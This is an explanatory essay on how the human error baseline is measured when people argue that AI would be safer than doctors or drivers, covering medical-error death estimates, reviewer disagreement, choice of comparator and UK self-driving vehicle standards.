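# Measuring the human error baseline when arguing that AI will be safer

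## The argument that AI will be safer than people, and the baseline it rests on

A human baseline is the rate of harm when people do a task, such as driving a car or diagnosing chest pain. Anyone who argues that an AI system would do the task more safely is comparing the system with that baseline. In medicine, the argument is usually that medical error kills about a quarter of a million Americans a year and AI makes fewer mistakes than doctors, or soon will, so AI doctors would save lives. The baseline in that argument is hard to measure because US death certificates have no place to record medical error. Researchers have to estimate the number of deaths, and their estimates range from about 22,000 to over 400,000 a year.

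Charlotte Blease makes an argument close to this form in *Could AI Save More Lives Than a Real Doctor?*, an article condensed from her 2025 book *Dr Bot*. Blease trained as a philosopher and now researches health informatics at Uppsala University. She writes that medical error causes over a quarter of a million US deaths a year, about a third of them through misdiagnosis. She grants that chatbots err too, but "the question is, who or what makes fewer mistakes?" She compares the death toll to four airliners, each carrying 170 people, crashing every week. Those crashes would kill 680 people a week, or about 35,000 a year, which is near the bottom of the published range. A quarter of a million deaths a year would mean about 680 a day. In Uppsala University's *AI saves more lives than doctors* (2025), Blease also worries about privacy, regulation, environmental costs and growing inequality.

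Robert Pearl, a former chief executive of The Permanente Medical Group, uses a much larger number. His 2026 column *What HBO's 'The Pitt' gets wrong about AI -- and what medicine misses* says that misdiagnoses contribute to nearly 400,000 American deaths a year and that preventable medical errors account for "another 250,000". Blease includes misdiagnosis in the quarter of a million, while Pearl adds it on top, so their baselines differ by about 400,000 deaths a year even though they argue for much the same conclusion. Pearl's test is whether generative AI "outperforms clinicians working alone", and he says even a modest improvement would save tens of thousands of lives. In The Fulcrum's *AI Could Save Thousands—So Why Is Healthcare Still Hitting the Brakes?*, he concludes that, given the lives already being lost, the safest course is to move faster with AI.

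Michael Rowe makes a related complaint about fairness in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*. He points to diagnostic error rates of 10–15% in primary care and to deaths from delayed treatment, and writes, "If potential error disqualifies AI, it should disqualify the existing system too." Rowe is writing about British patients, some of whom ask a chatbot because they cannot get an appointment. He argues that for these patients the alternative to AI is no care at all.

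Rowe is right that nobody should compare AI with a doctor who never errs. But by the same reasoning, anyone who compares AI with real doctors needs to find out how often those doctors do harm.

### Four premises

To get from a death toll to the conclusion that AI would save lives, an advocate needs four premises:

1. The death figure is right.
2. AI would avert the particular errors behind those deaths.
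3. AI would add no comparable harm of its own.
4. The figure describes the people and conditions that AI would replace.

Some of these failures would weaken the argument more than others. AI might still save lives, though fewer, if the death figure is ten times too high, but it would save none on balance if it adds as much harm as it removes.

The figure itself is in serious doubt. The number that Blease and Pearl use matches the estimate of 251,454 deaths a year in *Medical error* (Makary and Daniel, 2016), which averaged rates from earlier studies and applied the result to all US hospital admissions. Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016) replied in *Estimating deaths due to medical error* that the true toll is probably nearer 25,000, but the larger figure is still used. Martin Makary later headed the US Food and Drug Administration until he resigned in May 2026. While there, he described the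 agency as "here to promote AI", according to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*.

Even if the figure were right, Blease's own numbers attribute only about 83,000 of the 250,000 deaths to misdiagnosis, and a better diagnostician would not prevent most of the rest. Some of the high estimates include deaths that researchers attribute to pressure ulcers and infected intravenous lines, which hospitals prevent mainly through nursing and hygiene. UCLA Health's *Thoughtful adoption of some AI systems can improve care* responds to a reader who asked whether AI could reduce some 200,000 yearly deaths from error. It explains that the analysis behind that number also counted failures of the whole system, which can include insurance practices and lack of access to care. Makary and Daniel illustrate their case with a young transplant patient who died after a needle, inserted near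 her heart for a test she did not need, grazed her liver. An AI adviser might have talked her doctors out of the test, but it could not have stopped the needle from grazing her liver once they went ahead.

The strongest current claims for AI concern performance on tasks, not deaths. Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks, including listing possible diagnoses and choosing tests. They concede, as Medical Economics' *Trump picks Heidi Overton to lead the FDA* (2026) reports, that most of their evidence comes from simulations rather than real patient encounters. Two of the four have business interests in medical AI. The physician Sumant Ranji, replying in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on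 "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*, cites a randomised trial at Kenyan primary care clinics in which an AI tool improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed. The trial is a reason not to convert task scores directly into lives saved, though one trial of one tool cannot settle what AI will do elsewhere.

New harm is the least measured of the four. The cardiologist Eric Topol, an enthusiast, opens his case with the nearly 800,000 Americans a year who die or are permanently disabled through diagnostic error. Yet Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, writes that "we have no objective data" about benefit and harm to patients who consult AI directly. There are warning signs. Blease cites a 2024 study in which ChatGPT 4 recommended fewer scans for Black patients than for white ones, and Rowe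 cites a survey in which one in five people who used AI for health advice decided against seeing a professional because of that advice. Rowe fairly concludes that the advice should be improved, but some of those people presumably needed the appointment. Doctors are preparing for injuries. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*, report that the American Medical Association is lobbying for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

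Makary and Daniel counted only deaths among hospital inpatients, using rates from records dating from 2000 to 2008. Pearl expects AI to do most of its good outside hospitals, in managing chronic disease, where inpatient deaths are not a useful baseline. He also reports that two-thirds of doctors now use generative AI in their practice, so the clinician an autonomous system would replace in 2026 may already be using an AI tool, unlike anyone in the older studies.

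### One patient and four terms

Much of the dispute over the death figure comes from confusing four things, which can be distinguished in a single patient's case. Shojania and Dixon-Woods describe a man in intensive care whose organs are failing from sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection. His doctors give him an antibiotic that has caused him an allergic reaction before. He develops a rash, and they change the drug. A week later he dies of continuing organ failure.

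Prescribing that antibiotic was a *medical error*, which means choosing the wrong plan for an aim or carrying out the right plan incorrectly, whether or not harm follows. If a nurse had spotted the allergy in his notes and withheld the dose, the prescription would still have been an error, and safety researchers would call the episode a near miss.

The rash was an *adverse event*, meaning harm caused by medical care rather than by the illness. An adverse event can happen without a mistake. If neither the man nor his doctors had known of the allergy, the rash would still have been an adverse event, but nobody could have been expected to avoid it. Because an error led to the rash, it was a *preventable adverse event*.

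A *preventable death* is one that reviewers judge better care would have averted, usually with a probability above 50%. This man would probably have died even if he had received the right antibiotic from the start. His case therefore includes an error, a preventable adverse event and a death, but not a preventable death. If the drug had sent him into allergic shock and killed him within the hour, all four terms would apply.

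A count of patients who had an adverse event and later died includes some who died of something else. Shojania and Dixon-Woods object that several of the studies behind the high estimates of deaths from medical error had no stated method for separating those deaths from the ones the adverse event caused.

Even when no one dies, the number of adverse events counted depends on how the term is defined. AHRQ PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient safety agency, gives two definitions. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which reviewed hospital records from 1984, required an injury that prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a non-profit organisation, also includes injuries that only require extra monitoring or treatment. A rash that fades after a change of drug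 could count under the second definition but not the first.

Totals can also mix errors with harm that involved none. In 2000 the paediatrician Barbara Starfield added up several kinds of death from medical care, and her total has since been used to support "third leading cause" claims. According to Science Feedback's breakdown, the total was 225,000 deaths a year, of which 106,000 were from adverse effects of medication with no error involved. An AI system that never made a mistake could prescribe the same drugs and prevent none of those 106,000 deaths.

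### How reviewers find harm in patient files

Researchers who want a rate of harm mostly get it from patient files, using one of two methods. In *record review*, two experienced clinicians independently read each file in a sample and decide whether care injured the patient and, if so, whether better care could have prevented the injury. To study deaths, researchers can sample only patients who died and ask reviewers how likely it is that better care would have saved them. Reviewers can consider everything in the file, including how ill the patient was on arrival, which is necessary in the sepsis case. But the results depend on the reviewers' judgement. AHRQ PSNet notes that even highly trained reviewers usually agree only moderately on whether an adverse event took place, and that they may also disagree about whether it was preventable.

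A *trigger tool* is a list of warning signs that reviewers scan a patient's file for instead of reading all of it. The signs include a dose of naloxone (which reverses an opioid overdose), an abrupt order to stop a drug, and a return to surgery. A trigger doesn't prove harm by itself, since a surgeon may have planned the second operation. When reviewers find one, they read the surrounding notes to decide whether the patient was harmed. In the best-known version, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's Global Trigger Tool, a physician then checks their findings. For the man with sepsis, the order to stop the first antibiotic would be the trigger, and reviewers would record the rash as harm, but the search for triggers wouldn't explain why he died.

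Trigger tools are quick and find many adverse events. David Classen and colleagues used one on 795 admissions to three US hospitals and found adverse events in about a third of them. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000) reports that the two older record reviews behind the Institute of Medicine's 1999 report on medical error had found them in 2.9% to 3.7% of admissions. Much of that gap probably comes from a more sensitive search and a looser definition of harm, so it should not be read as a tenfold decline in care. Deaths were few in either case. Classen's team identified nine and, as Shojania and Dixon-Woods point out, did not separate preventable events from the rest.

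### How far apart the estimates are

The 1999 report *To Err Is Human*, by the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, estimated 44,000 to 98,000 deaths. Makary and Daniel list several later, higher estimates, including those from HealthGrades, a company that sells hospital ratings; the health department's Office of Inspector General, which looked only at patients in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65; and a literature review by John James. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *‘Medical errors are the third leading cause of death’ and other statistics* points to a lower estimate in a 2020 analysis by Yale University researchers, which the mainstream press appears to have ignored. Most of the deaths the researchers counted were of people with less than three months to live.

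| Estimated US deaths a year | Year | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| 44,000–98,000 | 1999 | Institute of Medicine |
| about 195,000 | 2004 | HealthGrades |
| 180,000 (Medicare patients only) | 2010 | Office of Inspector General |
| 210,000–400,000 | 2013 | James |
| 251,454 | 2016 | Makary and Daniel |
| about 25,000 | 2016 | Shojania and Dixon-Woods |
| about 22,000 | 2020 | Yale University researchers |

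The highest estimate is about eighteen times the lowest. Changes in hospital safety could hardly explain such a wide range, especially the difference between two estimates from the same year.

An inflated baseline for human error makes AI look safer than it is compared with people. Suppose that doctors' preventable errors kill 25,000 people a year and that an AI system doing the same work would kill 100,000. If the baseline were wrongly set at 250,000, the system would appear to save 150,000 lives a year, when it would actually cause 75,000 more deaths. Inflated figures also do harm outside the AI debate. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that critics fear these figures discourage people from seeking care, and notes that the National Rifle Association has used them to argue that malpractice is deadlier than gun accidents.

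A baseline can also be too low, which makes AI look worse by comparison, and counting only deaths can understate harm. Shojania and Dixon-Woods stress that most medical errors don't kill anyone, though they can leave patients in pain or disabled. The Association of Health Care Journalists cites a study of Massachusetts hospital patients in which 1% suffered a preventable adverse event that was serious, life-threatening or fatal. Missed diagnoses also go unrecorded in patient files because US hospitals perform few autopsies. Shojania has estimated that about 5% of deaths in US hospitals involve a missed diagnosis that, if caught in time, might have changed the outcome. With around 700,000 hospital deaths a year, that is about 35,000 deaths, more than the lower estimates' entire totals, though "might have" is a weaker test than a probability above 50%. A regulator who judged a diagnostic AI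 against the lower estimates alone could reject a system that catches diagnoses doctors miss.

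## Choosing whom to compare AI with and which harms to count

The comparator is the group of people, with their tools and working conditions, whose rate of harm serves as the human baseline. Whether an AI system looks safe or dangerous can depend on the comparator, so the choice should follow from the decision someone has to make. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn that evaluators often start from whatever data they have instead. Advocates make this mistake when they begin with the figure of a quarter of a million deaths.

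### The average practitioner and the careful one

The average practitioner is the right comparison when a decision affects a whole workforce. If a health service handed all its skin-cancer screening to an AI system, it would replace its good doctors along with its tired and careless ones, so the fair comparison is with the average of them all. Pearl makes this kind of comparison in asking whether AI outperforms clinicians working alone.

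The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or distracted, as the UK government points out in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). A driverless car could beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. A regulator therefore has reason to require better than average driving before licensing a driverless car, as British law does.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that road safety in Great Britain is better than it would be without them. Ministers cannot authorise a vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

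The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, put forward three possible standards in their review of self-driving vehicles. A vehicle could have to be as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When a previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

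The current government's draft statement, published on 17 June 2026, sets the minimum at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher standard. Ministers argue that nobody has defined a higher standard in measurable terms, and that it would go beyond a planned United Nations regulation and delay the safety benefits. They also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because too few self-driving vehicles operate in Britain to produce meaningful statistics and some police forces' collision records are unreliable.

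Officials will judge behaviour instead, using ten principles that include anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and interacting safely with emergency services. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The British consultation ran until 9 September, and BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, reports that the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for lane-keeping systems, under which a careful and competent driver is one skilled enough to start training as a driving examiner.

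The government reasons that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will be just as safe. That is plausible, but a vehicle could satisfy an examiner on every point and still fail in a way no human driver does. The Act also requires ministers to report each year on how the vehicles perform on the road, and those reports would have to identify such failures.

### The best expert, and people with their usual tools

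Comparing AI with the best available person makes sense when testing whether AI has passed the limits of human ability, or when a patient can actually see the leading specialist. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design and interpret research experiments, uses the best human attempt at each task as its baseline. It recruited 24 experienced researchers, and at least two attempted each task.

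Using the best of several human attempts makes the baseline considerably higher. If two experts each succeed on 60% of tasks, and their failures are unrelated, at least one of them succeeds on 84%. An AI system that succeeded on 75% would fall below that baseline but outperform either expert, so an employer who used the baseline to choose between the AI and one expert would make the wrong choice.

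Researchers can also set the human baseline too low by taking away people's tools. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a test in which a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a later Microsoft study, published in October 2026, the physicians had reference materials and the AI still did far better, so the lack of references did not explain the whole gap. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), doctors in several Google studies had to use an unfamiliar text chat to question actors playing patients.

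A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system needs to know how its staff perform with the tools they already have, which often include AI.

### People working with AI

A hospital whose clinicians use an AI tool can keep the two working together or let either work alone. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says that "physicians have to be in the loop". The physician Robert Wachter expects doctors aided by AI to provide the highest tier of care, with AI alone as medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors disagree, arguing in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that when AI is consistently better than physicians, a physician who steps in to correct it is likely to make care worse.

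Much of their case rests on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, before most research on current kinds of AI. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

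The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

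Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while those who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

More recent research, on generative AI, found a similar pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second finding is based on much less evidence, because only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone.

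The medical evidence is similar. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings. In every setting, clinicians with AI scored lower than the AI alone and higher than clinicians alone, though the gain was sometimes too small to rule out chance. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), since extended to 2026 models, asked 101 US physicians to write management plans. The physicians did better with AI than without it, but worse than many AI systems alone. They often left out good advice the AI had given them, and would have outscored the AI if they had used all of it. The scoring penalised any step a plan did not state, which may have hurt doctors who write briefly.

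People and AI working together sometimes do better than either alone. In a coding test that Khosravi and Huo cite, the AI alone solved 0.67% of tasks, programmers alone 18.89% and the two together 31.11%. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of end-of-life care, health professionals preferred physician-revised AI drafts to text written by a physician or an AI alone.

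How people and AI divide the work may matter too. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study in which 227 radiologists gained no accuracy on average from AI help, because they gave its output too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes letting AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the paper describes this part of its analysis as exploratory.

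Together, the studies give good reason to doubt that a human check always makes an AI system safer. They are weaker evidence for removing the check, because most of them measure average performance, and a doctor who often overrules good advice could still prevent a rare disaster.

Khosravi and Huo would keep a person paired with an AI only if the pair outperforms each of them alone. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* takes the narrower view that physicians with AI need only outperform physicians without it. That test is enough where the law requires a physician to decide, but it cannot show whether the law should change.

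### No service at all

Rowe points out that some people would get no care without AI. He reports that one in seven people in the UK now turn to a chatbot instead of seeing their GP, though only a quarter of them gave waiting times as a reason. Many of the others could presumably have seen a GP, so the right comparison for them would be a GP.

Wu and colleagues studied 100 cases, based on real ones, in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Following an AI model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing could have caused it in 37%, more than with any of the models. But these patients already had a doctor, who would probably have done something without the specialist. People on waiting lists may also get care eventually, or go to an emergency department if they get worse, so waiting is probably more harmful than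 prompt care but less harmful than no care.

### An invented example

Imagine an AI service that advises people with chest pain whether to go to hospital. The table gives invented results for 10,000 similar patients under each of four arrangements, counting everyone who dies within 30 days.

| Who advises the patients | All deaths | Deaths that reviewers blame on bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 120 | 0 |
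| Average clinician | 60 | 25 |
| AI service | 50 | 5 |
| Careful and competent clinician | 40 | 6 |

A health service that replaced its whole range of clinicians with the AI would prevent 10 deaths for every 10,000 patients. A hospital that replaced only careful, competent clinicians with it would cause 10 more. On a remote island with no clinician, the AI would prevent 70. A regulator who applied the British driving standard, which requires AI to match a careful, competent human, everywhere would reject the AI and leave the islanders without medical advice. Approving the AI only for places like the island would be better.

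### Blamed harm and total harm

The last column of the table shows *blamed harm*, the deaths that someone attributes to an error. The column before it shows *total harm*, all the deaths under each option from any cause. Having nobody advise the patients looks safest by blamed harm, because nobody can then give bad advice. The AI also appears slightly safer than the careful clinician by this measure, with 5 deaths against 6, although 10 more patients die with the AI than with the clinician.

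Suppose the AI often tells patients, reasonably, that they can stay at home, but doesn't say which symptoms should later send them to hospital. Some of them die the following week. Reviewers looking for the mistakes clinicians usually make might find the advice sound and blame nobody. The total number of deaths would still include these patients, even if no one ever works out what went wrong. Omissions are a real concern, since Wu and colleagues found that they made up more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors.

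Counting only the harm that reviewers blame on error can also miss some of an AI system's benefits. If the AI recognised a heart condition that no reasonable clinician would have spotted, it could prevent a death that reviewers would never have blamed on error.

The same problem arises in driving. The UK consultation repeats a government figure that human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in 2020. Even if driverless cars prevented all of these, total collisions would fall by less than 88%, because the cars will have some of their own. If they prevented 880 collisions out of 1,000 and caused 300 new ones, 420 would remain, a fall of 58%. Witnesses to the London Assembly Transport Committee's inquiry, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), described vehicles that hesitated, made unexpected manoeuvres and dealt poorly with emergency services. Collision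 counts would omit a patient who died because a stationary car delayed an ambulance. Testing the Act's second aim, that roads should be safer than they would otherwise be, requires counting total harm.

Researchers can count both kinds of harm. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report the Kenyan trial that Ranji cites. Independent reviewers judged that the AI tool had caused none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions during the trial. The researchers also compared the two groups directly, which required no judgment about what caused each event. Among patients whose clinicians had the tool, 14 died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 among the rest.

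A difference of three patients is far too small to show that the tool helped. Total harm includes many deaths that no advice could have prevented, and these make a real effect harder to detect. The researchers report that detecting a modest effect on such rare events would have required more than 100,000 patients. Comparing totals is also fair only if the two groups would have had equally good outcomes with the same care.

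### Matching the two sides

Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, and it has to be counted the same way for the AI and the humans it is compared with. Suppose the AI's 10,000 patients held 25,000 conversations with it, while the careful clinician saw each patient once. The AI's 50 deaths would come to 20 per 10,000 conversations, against 40 per 10,000 visits to the clinician. The AI would look twice as safe, even though more of its patients died. Lin and colleagues describe a similar problem in US federal crash reports on automated vehicles, which list incidents without the miles driven and sometimes contain several reports of one crash.

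The AI and human error rates must also use the same threshold for severity. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only when all three physicians rating it agreed, and otherwise put it in a lower category. Their severe-error rates for AI would look too low beside a human rate from a study in which one reviewer's opinion was enough. Their figures also measure potential harm, so they shouldn't be compared with counts of patients who were actually injured.

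The British draft principles say that comparisons should use unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding human drivers in similar places. That fits the Act's first aim, but the second requires a comparison with whoever would otherwise be driving, including drunk drivers. A driverless taxi in London might mostly replace professional drivers, whose safety record could differ from that of either group. The London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's roads.

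Both sides of the comparison also need the same follow-up period. The Kenyan researchers followed patients for 14 days, which is long enough to notice an untreated infection but usually too short for a missed cancer. The date of the baseline matters too, because human skills change. Medical Economics reports signs that doctors who perform endoscopies lost some skill after they began using AI. If that happens widely, a baseline measured after AI arrives will make unaided doctors look worse, and AI will look better partly because it reduced their skill.

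## Judging preventability when reviewers disagree

*Preventable Deaths at Acute Care Hospitals* (Kobewka, 2016) describes a case in which four doctors read the same summary of a patient's care and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely it was that good care would have prevented his death. Their answers were 0, 10, 85 and 100. The patient was an elderly man who came into The Ottawa Hospital after falls and a large loss of weight. He developed pneumonia, then a bowel infection. On his last day he complained of shoulder pain, his blood pressure fell, and he died within 24 hours.

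The average is 49%, so this death falls just short of the usual threshold for a preventable one, a probability above 50%. Two of the four doctors would have counted it as preventable. Human baselines in medicine come mostly from judgements like these. When researchers count something rare, mistakes in each direction usually don't cancel out, so disagreement between reviewers can distort the baseline.

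### Why mistakes inflate a rare count

Suppose better care would have prevented 2% of the deaths in a hospital. A reviewer reads the files with a *sensitivity* of 70%, meaning she recognises 70% of the preventable deaths, and a *specificity* of 95%, meaning she correctly judges 95% of the rest not preventable. Out of 1,000 deaths, 20 are preventable, and she labels 14 of those preventable. She also wrongly labels 5% of the other 980, or 49 deaths, preventable. Her total is 63 deaths, or 6.3%, more than three times the true share.

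The reviewer missed only six preventable deaths, but there were 980 unpreventable deaths that she could wrongly label preventable. Fewer than a quarter of the deaths she listed as preventable actually were. Reading more files would make her estimate more precise but no more accurate, because she would still arrive at 6.3% with 100,000 of them. Kobewka gives a starker example, in which 1% of people have a disease but a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity comes back positive for 10.8% of those tested.

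The general formula adds the correct labels to the false ones:

apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Anyone who knows the reviewer's error rates can rearrange it to recover the true rate:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the invented reviewer, that gives (0.063 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.013 / 0.65 = 0.02, the 2% the example started with.

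The correction is only as accurate as its error rates, and specificity matters most. If the reviewer's specificity were really 97%, the same 6.3% would imply that 4.9% of deaths were preventable. At 94% it would imply 0.5%, and at 93% the formula returns a negative number, so the error rates cannot be right for those ratings. By contrast, lowering sensitivity from 70% to 60% raises the estimate only from 2% to 2.4%.

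Noise can also lower a count. With this reviewer's error rates, the count is too high when the true share of preventable deaths is below about 14% and too low when it is above that. If half of all deaths were preventable, she would report 37.5%.

Researchers often use several reviewers and a voting rule. Here is what different rules would give for the same 1,000 deaths, if three reviewers with these error rates made their mistakes independently:

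| Who has to call the death preventable | Share labelled preventable |
|---|---|
| Any one of three reviewers | 15.9% |
| A single reviewer working alone | 6.3% |
| At least two of three | 2.3% |
| All three | 0.7% |

The true share is 2% in every row. In real studies, the estimate also depends on the voting rule. Kobewka describes a 1988 study in which three physicians rated each of 182 deaths. They judged 27% of the deaths probably preventable by majority vote and 14% by unanimous vote.

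With these error rates, an AI system judged by a unanimous panel of three, as in the study by Wu and colleagues, would look nine times safer than doctors judged by a single reviewer, even if both caused preventable deaths at the same true rate.

Noise also hides real improvement. If an AI system prevented 10 of the 20 preventable deaths, the single reviewer's count would fall from 63 to 56, a drop of 11%. An advocate who accepted the count of 63 and assumed that AI would prevent half of those deaths would promise about 31 lives saved, three times the real benefit.

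The problem comes from classifying each death as either preventable or not. *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* (2026), a paper on how to run clinical trials, explains that random error in a continuous measure makes an average less precise but doesn't bias it. Hayward and Hofer used this in 2001 by adding up reviewers' probabilities instead of applying a 50% threshold.

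### How much reviewers disagree

Researchers describe the noise in ratings by their *reliability*, the share of the variation that reflects real differences between cases and not the reviewers or chance. It runs from 0 to 1. Many studies report a related statistic, *kappa*, which measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

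Raw agreement can make reviewers seem much more reliable than they are. Two reviewers with the error rates in the example would agree on 89.9% of deaths. But because both label nearly every death not preventable, they would agree on 88.2% by chance, and their kappa is only 0.14. When one of them labels a death preventable, the other agrees about one time in five.

Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, measured how much reviewers' judgments varied on two sets of real files. In the British set, 22 specialists reviewed the deaths of 191 people over 65 who had been admitted with respiratory complaints. In the American set, 13 physicians reviewed 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals. All the reviewers had received training, and each file had about three and a half reviews on average. For every death, the reviewer chose one of five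 categories, from "definitely" to "definitely not" preventable, and also rated its preventability from 0 to 100.

The reliability of a single review was 0.27 in Britain and 0.23 in the United States, so roughly three-quarters of the variation was noise. On the five-category scale, differences in how strict reviewers were overall accounted for 14% of the variation in Britain and 17% in the United States. Around 60% in both countries came from reviewers responding differently to particular cases or being inconsistent. Dropping the harshest reviewers would therefore have removed only a small part of the noise.

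In each country, reviewers judged a death probably or definitely preventable in about 9% of individual ratings. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues then used a statistical model to remove the noise and estimate how an average reviewer would rate each death. By that estimate, less than 1% of deaths were probably or definitely preventable. In the British set, the middle half of the ratings ran from 3 to 28 on a 0–100 scale before the noise was removed, and from 7 to 18 afterward.

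The model estimates what the average reviewer believes, and the average reviewer may be wrong, so this result does not prove that better care could have saved fewer than 1% of these patients. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues argue strongly against using such ratings for "a casualty count", because nobody has shown that a death rated at 40 is twice as likely to have been preventable as one rated at 20. They think the ratings at best put deaths in the right order. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) point out in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* that a 50% cut-off can also undercount, because it ignores every death with a smaller chance of prevention. The result does show that the raw 9% overstated even the reviewers' collective judgment.

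Reliability is usually low in this research. *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies published from 1985 to 2017. When reviewers judged whether a death was preventable, kappa for a single review ranged from 0.10 to 0.50, though the lowest value came from only 15 cases. For adverse events, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.76. In most of the studies, the reviewers' training did not include a definition of preventability, which probably reduced agreement.

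Some of these kappa values may understate reliability. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* describes an experiment in which kappa averaged about 0.24 when the true reliability was about 0.56. But the British and American results are also low, and they do not depend on kappa because they come from dividing up the variation in the ratings directly.

### How many reviewers it takes

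Averaging several independent reviews improves reliability by an amount that a formula from 1910 predicts. It carries the names of the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has reliability

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With a reliability of 0.25, one part of the variation in the ratings is real and three parts are noise. Averaging 12 reviews leaves the real part unchanged but divides the noise by 12, from 3 parts to 0.25. The real share is then 1 / 1.25, or 0.8. The formula gives the same answer: (12 × 0.25) / (1 + 11 × 0.25) = 3 / 3.75 = 0.8.

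Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use a reliability of 0.8 as the level for deciding whether a particular death was preventable. The next table applies the formula to other starting points.

| Reliability of one review | Average of three reviews | Reviews needed for 0.8 | Reviews needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.33 | 25 | 56 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 12 | 27 |
| 0.35 | 0.62 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 4 | 9 |

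The third row matches the 2019 review's advice that a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of a single case before using that case to change procedures or punish someone.

Studies of preventable death use far fewer reviewers than this. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) examined published and unpublished research on US hospitals and found that most estimates relied on one to three physicians per case. In their simulations, which used data from those studies, a majority vote of three reviewers overestimated the rate of preventable deaths by 50% to 100%, compared with a reliable measurement such as 50 reviewers per case. The average of three reviews in the simulations had a reliability of about 0.45. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that implies about 0.21 for one review and 0.93 for 50.

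An overestimate of 50% to 100% is much larger than in the invented example, where a majority vote produced 2.3% instead of 2%. This is probably because the example treats all non-preventable deaths as equally easy to recognize. Real files include borderline cases, which two of the three reviewers can quite often misjudge as preventable.

Hayward and colleagues found that measures with low to moderate reliability generally produce substantial overestimates when the true rate is below 20%. Nearly every modern estimate of preventable hospital deaths is below that threshold. In the 2019 review, the middle half of the larger studies since 2008 estimated that 3% to 6% of deaths were preventable, and the true figures could well be lower.

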